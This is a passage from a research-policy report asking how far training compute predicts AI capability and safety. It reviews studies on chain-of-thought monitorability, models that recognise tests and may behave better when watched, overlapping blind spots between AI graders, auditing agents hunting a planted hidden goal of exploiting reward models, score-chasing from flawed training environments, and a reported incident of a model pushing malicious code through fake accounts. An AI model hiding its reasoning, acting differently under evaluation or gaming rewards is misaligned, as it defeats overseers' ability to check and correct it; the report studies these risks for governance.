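Most leading models now write a passage of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It is far easier to read than a graph of features, but it helps an auditor only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or removing it, and checking whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the model probably did not depend on it.

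The results varied widely between eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Reasoning changed more than 60 per cent of answers to algebra word problems but less than 10 per cent of answers to easy science questions. On most of the eight sets, larger models depended less on reasoning. The researchers then used sums whose difficulty they could control. For sums of the same difficulty, larger models depended less on written reasoning, and models of the same size depended less on it when the sums were easier. A simple explanation for both patterns is that a model needs to write down its working only when it can't solve the problem without it.

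A model's written reasoning can be correct even if its answer doesn't depend on it, just as a mathematician who already knows a result can still write a valid proof of it. But an auditor who reads the reasoning to learn why the model gave that answer may be reading a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

The models in that study were prompted to write out their reasoning. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, which has made written reasoning more informative in some respects. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that models monitoring another model for misbehaviour did better when they read its chain of thought than when they saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. A developer can also match the ability of a larger model by running a smaller one for longer, which makes the reasoning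 easier to monitor but uses more inference compute.

A model's reasoning is also less trustworthy if the model can control what it writes. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning when asked to. In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect tapered off, while more post-training and longer thinking both reduced control. These results suggest that using compute to train a larger model makes its reasoning slightly less trustworthy, while using it for post-training does the opposite. Eight months later Wang and colleagues concluded in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning, because better pre-training lets them do more without writing it down and reinforcement learning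 can increase their control over what they write.

The effect of reinforcement learning on how easily a model's reasoning can be monitored probably depends on how developers do it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that reasoning sometimes became easier to monitor early in this training, but that the gain depended strongly on the training data. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, aimed for this gain directly by adding a stage of post-training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. They tried it on three models whose reasoning other training had made less readable, and it helped all three. Nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model, but the experiment suggests that scale does not inevitably make reasoning unreadable.

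The effect of pre-training looks harder to remove. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models can do more without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, it drops from about 6.8 to 6.6 between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so more compute should make models less dependent on written reasoning, as should anything else that improves their predictions. Some architecture changes add to the effect.

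In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Outsiders have trouble following these changes, partly because developers publish little about them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers should publish and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covers all four.

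### Tests that the model recognises

Testing a model's behaviour doesn't require understanding how it works, but it assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked for this in 15 models from four families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier on the models' internal signals to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The classifier did better on larger models, and the improvement followed a regular curve.

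This paper links test recognition to model size more directly than any other evidence, but it measures less than its title suggests. Larger models represent most distinctions more clearly, and a model can carry the information that a prompt looks like a test without acting on it. An auditor needs to know whether that information changes the model's behavior.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models' suspicion that they are being tested affects what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores how strongly the model's internal signs of suspicion are connected to something it did. The judge found a connection to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models.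 cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might do something harmful because it believes nothing is at stake.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a set of tests exposes nine out of ten dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well during them, that chance rises to about 6 per cent. If all of them do, it is 10 per cent, the same as before testing. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others, so the rule of three no longer puts a limit on the failure rate. Failing a test is still evidence that a model is dangerous, unless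 the model misbehaved only because it took the situation for a game.

Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in tests that followed an incident in 2026. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing that they were being tested. The test results alone could not settle the question, because either could make the models behave better in tests.

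### Examiners that make the same mistakes

People can't read millions of transcripts, so developers use models to grade other models. This works best when the grader's mistakes are independent of the other model's. Suppose each model gets one question in ten wrong. The grader will miss about one in ten of the other model's mistakes if their errors are independent, but all of them if both models get the same questions wrong for the same reason.

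Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' errors overlap. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (a − e) / (1 − e),

where a is how often the two models agree and e is how often they would agree if their errors were independent. For two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on questions with four options, e is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65 per cent. If they in fact agree 90 per cent of the time, their similarity is 0.71. The full version of the measure uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so that it also registers near misses.

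Models used as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. In a separate test, models trained on another model's labels improved more when the two had different strengths. A comparison of well over a hundred models found that their errors became more similar as capability rose. If that continues, models used to check other models will become less independent of them as developers come to rely on those checks more.

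Part of this trend may come from the questions. As models improve, the questions they still get wrong are increasingly those with a tempting wrong answer or a faulty answer key, and even unrelated models would fail those in the same way. The formula corrects for the models' accuracy but not for this change in the questions. Whatever the cause, a blind spot shared by the examiner and the model it examines would still hide mistakes from an auditor. Using an examiner from another developer should help, but the benefit would be smaller if most developers train on much the same web text.

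### Capability or training compute

The autoencoder experiment gives the strongest evidence of an effect of scale itself, but its larger models were also more capable. Gao and colleagues expected to need many features because GPT-4's abilities are so broad. If they are right, a small model with equally broad abilities might need nearly as many. Testing this would require two models of the same size and design, one much more skilled than the other, and an equally good autoencoder for each.

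The experiment on sums suggests that capability affects how readable a model's written reasoning is, since making a problem easier had the same effect as making the model larger. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because a small model that thinks for longer can match a large one and still be easier to monitor. Pre-training is the main way to improve what a model can do in a single pass through its network, which leaves no written trace. Compute used for pre-training should therefore reduce readability more than the same amount used for inference. A compute threshold can't isolate this effect, because training compute includes post-training, and better data or a new architecture can lower a model's perplexity with no increase in compute.

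Recognition of tests rises with size among open-weight models. Across the Claude models it rose from one release to the next, but training compute may not explain that, since Anthropic has not said which of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Newer models may also have been trained on more text about AI testing, since discussions of it now appear in training data. The overlap in models' errors rose with capability across models from many developers, but this is weak evidence about compute, because a small model distilled from a large one could well share its errors despite using a fraction of the training compute.

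### Automated audits

Progress in AI makes models harder to check, but it has also produced models that can do some of the checking. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier exercise at Anthropic, in which researchers trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the models that score answers during training. They then asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not.

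In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the task to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single investigation found the hidden goal 13 per cent of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Software can easily repeat an investigation, and if investigations were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75 per cent of the time. Combining the findings is probably difficult because somebody still has to recognise the correct one among the wrong ones. A different agent, designed to try many lines of questioning quickly, found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had planted in test models.

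These rates are too low for a clean report to prove that a model is safe, but a tool that finds a hidden goal even 42 per cent of the time is better than not looking. The rates date from 2025, and auditing agents should improve as the underlying models do. However, the researchers knew what flaws they had planted, and one that arises by accident in training may be harder to find. The success rates also don't show how often an agent reports problems that aren't there.

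The agents and the models they examined were also all versions of Claude, so they may have shared blind spots of the kind Goel and colleagues measured. The target in the hidden-goal exercise was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model already several months old. A developer with a new frontier model has no stronger model to audit it, so the developer must use an older model or the new one itself.

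## Statistical studies of compute, capability and safety across models

Most of the experiments above compare models that one developer trained similarly. A regulator has to deal with hundreds of models from dozens of developers, who use different data and methods and release their models years apart. Studies of models from many developers show how well training compute predicts ability and safety across such varied models, and how quickly that relationship changes as methods improve.

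### How closely ability follows compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's compute as 6 × parameters × tokens and took its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted the equation

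ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder,

where y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures better methods that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's private methods, and the remainder is whatever is peculiar to one model.

The estimated slope b was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.79, or 2.2. That would raise a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent, but a score of 90 per cent only to 95. When the best models already score close to 100 per cent on a test, even a large increase in compute raises their scores very little.

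The whole equation explains 53 per cent of the variation in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues divided this among the factors by adding them in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit. Compute explains 32 per cent, and developer and period together about 21 per cent. The other 47 per cent is specific to individual models. Among 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45 per cent.

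Compute's share is low partly because of how the sample was built. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard where anyone could submit an altered version of someone else's model, and 770 of them derive from 211 base models. When the developer of an altered version did not report a token count, the researchers used the base model's count. Compute cannot explain differences between models that have the same compute in the data.

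Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found a much closer relationship in a smaller set of well-known models. Among base models, the rank correlation between compute and general ability was 0.965. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A high value is easier to reach when models differ greatly in size. Compute can reliably distinguish a model with half a billion parameters from one with 70 billion and still fail to rank two leading models.

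For a regulator, the more useful figure is how far a single model can stray from the trend. After allowing for developer and period, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model has about a one in eight chance of outperforming another from the same developer and period that used ten times as much compute, which is the gap between the EU and Californian thresholds.

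### Private methods and the frontier

Expressed as multiples of compute, the developer terms show that DeepSeek used its compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times. Mertens and colleagues call such advantages "secret sauce", which they say may include the use of a teacher model. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped produce the training text for Microsoft's phi-4. The compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4o is not counted in phi-4's total, so part of Microsoft's apparent efficiency may come from OpenAI's compute.

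Compute matters much more in accounting for progress at the frontier. The best model in the first period of the study was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30 per cent, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85 per cent. The equation divides the difference as follows:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared by all developers | +0.7 |
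| The developer's private methods | +0.3 |
| Peculiarities of the two models | −1.3 |
| Total (components rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than 100 per cent of the improvement, and the negative entry means that GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute would suggest. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier.

That figure is probably too high. It depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 FLOP to train, more than four times the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, which is about 9.4 × 10^26 for the much newer GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-4.5 took no more than that, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.4. The choice of slope, b, makes a bigger difference. Among the major developers' larger models, b is only 0.47, and using that value with the original compute estimate gives a contribution of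 1.7, about two-thirds of the improvement. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside estimates, compute was still the main source of progress at the frontier.

Release dates are another problem, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Suppose that better methods also triple what a given amount of compute can do each year. Together, these gains equal a 12-fold annual increase in compute, of which 56 per cent on a logarithmic scale comes from compute itself. Someone who plotted ability against compute alone would see a nearly perfect correlation and attribute the whole gain to compute. The period terms are meant to prevent this, but they correct for it only roughly because the study has just three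 periods.

### Epoch AI's capability index

A single test also stops distinguishing between the best models once they approach full marks. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests on one scale, so that newer, harder tests can take over from older ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistics behind it. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two points set the scale for all other scores.

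Epoch AI charts the index against release date. For Meta's Llama models one can also set it against compute, because Meta has published their sizes and the amount of training text, about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3.1:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 8 × 10^22 | 98 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8 × 10^23 | 114 |
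| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7 × 10^23 | 115 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 6 × 10^24 | 125 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | 129 |

Within each generation, models trained with more compute score higher. A tenfold increase added about 15 points in Llama 2, while the nearly sixfold step to the largest Llama 3.1 model added only 3.5. The error bands of the two largest Llama 3.1 models overlap. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 8B used about the same training compute and scored about the same, although Meta trained them a year apart. Meta trained the smaller model on far more text than is compute-optimal to make it cheap to run, which may hide an improvement in Meta's methods.

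Compute predicts the index less well for reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Since OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, the leading score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, while GPT-4.5, a larger model released two months earlier without reasoning training, scored 138.

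### Whether safety scores follow compute

Ren and colleagues asked whether tests that developers present as measures of safety really measure something other than ability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. A standard technique called principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most:

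ability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂,

where each z is a model's rescaled score on one test and each w is that test's weight. This single number captured 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that was good at one test was usually good at the others.

The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this number and each safety score, reversing scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They did the same with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate. A selection of the results shows how much the trend depends on the test:

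| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with ability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows fewer American stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
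| GCG | Refuses harmful requests that end in a specially computed string | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The scores that rise with compute mostly reflect knowledge. ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what people would consider wrong, but a model that can do this may still act wrongly. The ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68, so ETHICS follows general ability more closely than many ability tests do. Ren and colleagues judge that about half of the safety tests they examined largely measure ability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a better score and call it progress on safety, a practice the researchers named safetywashing.

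Compute correlates only weakly with bias and with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The study's sample of 21 models is too small to distinguish a weak trend from none, since a rank correlation below about 0.43 could easily arise by chance. Differences between developers may also hide a trend, because a small model from a careful developer can outperform a large one from a careless developer. Howe and colleagues found that within one family of safety-trained models, larger ones resisted attacks better.

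The strongest negative correlations are for WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The correlation with compute was −0.83 for the chemistry questions and −0.86 for computer security. This result was almost inevitable, since models trained with more compute do better on most exams. It does support the misuse argument's claim that models with more general skill also have more dangerous knowledge, at least for models of that period whose developers had not removed such knowledge. It doesn't show whether the knowledge would help a person do harm.

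Ren and colleagues' result on sycophancy conflicts with most of the newer tests, in which larger models flatter users less. This may be partly because several of the newer tests use questions with a right answer. The models Ren and colleagues studied also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers may have trained later models specifically to resist flattery.

A safety score's correlation with ability can depend as much on how researchers calculate the score as on what they set out to measure. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions whose context settles the answer and others whose context leaves it open. Scores on the first kind had a correlation of 0.77 with ability, and scores on the second −0.37. Measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, also differed. The Brier score, a common measure that mixes calibration with accuracy,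 had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. Someone could therefore choose a measure to show either that safety improves with scale or that it does not.

Anthropic has since published a small comparison that avoids some of these problems. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article on pacing AI development, gives misalignment scores for four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. Scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. If size had no effect, the four scores would fall in this order by chance one time in 24.

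This is evidence against the claim that larger models are harder to control, but Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better partly because it recognised the audit. Kaplan attributes the result to stronger pre-trained models generalising better from alignment training. Heavy reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect, because a flaw in one of Anthropic's thousands of training environments can teach a model to chase scores. If so, control depends on how a developer divides compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, which total compute does not show.

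### How fast the compute for a fixed ability falls

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes two ways to measure improvements in algorithmic efficiency. One is to take a model that was at the frontier when it came out, find later models that matched its score with less compute, and fit a line through them if there are at least three. The other is to hold compute roughly constant and measure how many points scores rise each year. The first is more relevant to compute thresholds because it shows when an ability that once took 10^26 FLOP will take less.

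The most widely cited estimate of efficiency gains in language models is from Ho and colleagues (2024). *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) reports that they found efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 13 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a range of 1.9 to 4.8. Later papers often round it to three, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) does.

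If efficiency improves g-fold each year, an ability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C = C₀ / g^t

after t years. At a threefold yearly gain, what took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 after ln(10) / ln(3), or about 2.1 years, and 10^24 after about 4.2. This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described, before any fall in the price of chips. Over the range of Ho and colleagues' estimate, a tenfold reduction would take between 1.5 and 3.6 years.

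Newer estimates vary far more. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published figures for the reduction in compute needed that range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 60-fold, a tenfold reduction takes less than seven months. A lawmaker who revised a threshold every two years would be roughly on time at the low end, but at the high end the compute needed would have fallen more than 3,000-fold by the first revision.

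Such estimates can differ widely even when they come from the same data. Mertens and colleagues found that shared methods reduced the compute needed for a given MMLU-Pro score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. For a test of difficult mathematics, the reduction was 11-fold. Measured by the smallest model from a major developer to score 15 per cent, the compute needed fell about 50-fold. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold. The first two figures are averages across models, while the last two are based only on the smallest models to reach the score, which are unusual by definition.

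According to the fitted equation, almost all of the 7.5-fold gain came between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. Methods may have stalled in 2024, but three broad periods are probably too few to show a yearly rate. The 50-fold figure depends on the final record-holder, Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into it. Minitron's total of 10^21.4 FLOP leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

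*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* questions whether efficiency improves with time. It attributes 88 per cent of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to developers replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer and adopting the balance between parameters and text that the Chinchilla paper recommended. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones, so part of what looks like steady yearly progress would come from developers using more compute each year.

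If that is right, a group with a small budget gains less from better methods than the 2.1-year example suggests, and progress would slow if compute stopped growing. But the estimate relies on extrapolation and covers only the period before reasoning models appeared.

### What the total leaves out

When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to an article by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. A single compute total worked fairly well then because nearly all the compute went on the same activity. Reasoning training changed this, as Epoch AI shows by comparing GPT-4o with o1-high, OpenAI's o1 reasoning model set to think for a long time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1-high scored 77 per cent. On the hardest questions in a mathematics test,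 the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent.

Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. OpenAI has confirmed neither. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, 10 per cent more pre-training compute would have lowered the reducible part of the loss by less than 2 per cent. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training, because o1-high also used far more inference compute on each question. Neither the reasoning training nor the extra inference would have added much to a total measured in training FLOP.

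The gain may have taken unusually little compute because reasoning training was new. Epoch AI estimated that the compute developers used for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that starts at 10 per cent of pre-training compute catches up within months, and then it can't keep growing faster than the developer's supply of chips. The compute needed for further gains from reasoning training would then noticeably raise the total, though each unit could still add more ability than a unit used for pre-training.

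OpenAI's own measurements support the comparison. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training loss of the company's models and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on it. Kaplan replied with a comparison between loss and ability, using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which 机器之心 reports:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Ability score |
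|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their ability scores are 22 points apart. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A limit on compute could have the same flaw, since GPT-4.5 was by all accounts the larger training run. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had identical losses, 0.279 on Anthropic's scale, while their ability scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

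The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's pre-training loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Epoch AI's index did not speed up to the same extent, according to 机器之心.

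The relationship between loss and ability therefore changed at least twice in four years. First, reasoning training raised ability without lowering loss, and then loss fell much faster than ability rose. Some of the second change may be an artefact of how OpenAI measures loss, which is on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this produced the bend in the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it. The curve also does not show whether OpenAI lowered its loss with more compute or with better data and methods.

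Distillation breaks the link between compute and ability in a different way, because some of the compute behind a student model's ability is counted in its teacher's total. An early example is DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with about 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta later distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Counting only the student's compute leaves out both the compute used to train the teacher and the compute the teacher used to produce its outputs.

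Other compute goes into models that never reach the public. Developers train reward models to score answers during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's researchers partly credited theirs for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers also use models to write and filter training text. Generating text for phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data and Executive Order 14110 did not, so the same model could have had a different compute total under each.

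Tools can raise a model's ability after training without any more training compute. Epoch AI found that o3 did much better with tools than without them, and it describes how Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model a stronger programmer by connecting it to files and other software. All these changes make compute a less accurate measure of an individual model's ability. Epoch AI still expects the most advanced abilities to appear first among the developers that use the most compute, and it defends using compute to decide which models to examine.

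### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

McCandlish's post of 4 December 2026 is the clearest evidence so far of how weak the link between training compute and capability has become at the frontier. According to the post, most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their figures. Developers usually keep such numbers secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them would reduce Anthropic's competitive advantage.

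Public estimates for leading models are much higher than the limit McCandlish gave. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10^26, is more than nine times that limit. The two numbers describe different companies' models, so both can be right. A ninefold difference in efficiency would be large, but Mertens and colleagues found larger gaps, both between developers and between models from the same developer. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra could also be wrong by a factor of three or more.

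Estimates for Claude itself were also too high, as a reply to backslashN's forum post illustrates. The commenter, Vladimir Nesov, had estimated the training compute of Anthropic's Opus 4 models by assuming about 650 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total. That gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After McCandlish's disclosure, Nesov revised the guess to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

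Most of Nesov's original assumptions came from hardware and prices. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic used an 8-bit number format. With a more precise 16-bit format, the same chips would perform about half as many operations in the same time. Nesov also halved the assumed amount of hardware, from the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000. Together, these changes cut the total to about a quarter, which brings it below 10^26 operations. Outsiders can't see which number format or how much hardware a company uses, so their estimates of a secret training run could be wrong by a similar factor.

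The disclosure also allows for exceptions, since it covers only "most" models. Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 10^26 FLOP. That is hard to reconcile with the statement that some models below that threshold advanced the frontier. In Epoch AI's list of record scores, which runs to the summer of 2026, the only Claude model from that year is Fable 5. Either Fable 5 used less than 10^26 FLOP, or McCandlish was judging the frontier by a measure other than Epoch AI's index, such as programming skill.

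Distillation could also explain part of the difference. Nesov suggests that Anthropic may have improved Opus 4.8 by distilling from the larger Mythos 5. This is a guess, but if it is right, the total for Opus 4.8 leaves out much of the compute that made it capable. An accurate figure for one model's training can therefore understate the compute that a competitor starting from nothing would need.

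McCandlish's disclosure also conflicts with Mertens and colleagues' conclusion that compute drives the frontier, partly because their data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. They report that including the ten reasoning models they had left out makes progress at the frontier depend less on scale, though compute remains the largest factor. The relationship may also have changed since March 2025. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that total training compute is now a much worse measure of ability than pre-training loss, and that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on one model.

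If competitors increase their training compute 4.1-fold a year and their efficiency threefold, a developer that keeps its training runs the same size has to improve its efficiency about 12-fold a year to keep up. That is four times the historical rate estimated by Ho and colleagues, but well within the range of newer estimates. Such a developer would still need a great deal of computing power for the experiments used to find better methods, which developers don't count towards the training compute of any one model.

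## Trials with people and tests of dangerous skills

An uplift trial compares what people achieve with access to a model to what others achieve with only the internet. This tests the misuse claim directly, but is a much weaker test of whether compute is responsible. None of the biology and cybersecurity trials described here varied training compute. They used models current at the time, so they can show how much those models help, but not whether models trained with less compute would have helped as much.

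### Novices in a laboratory

The largest trial involving physical work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete, without being taught how, five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

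The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four participants with models did so (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance (p = 0.76).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rate they observed, a doubling would have meant about ten successes against five, a difference that could arise by chance. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

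The secondary results weakly suggest a modest benefit. Participants with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. In cell culture, which came closest, 69 per cent succeeded with models and 55 per cent without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 per cent (p = 0.025), but one significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who got that far was larger in the group with models. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold benefit, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

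A benefit larger than about 2.6-fold is therefore unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. They evidently expect other barriers to limit the effect. The trial did not test two of those barriers, getting the materials and setting up a working laboratory, because the researchers supplied both.

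### What held the novices back

The usual explanation for the result is that novices lack tacit knowledge, and some of the trial's data support it. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, and participants who had access to models considered them less useful in week eight than in week two.

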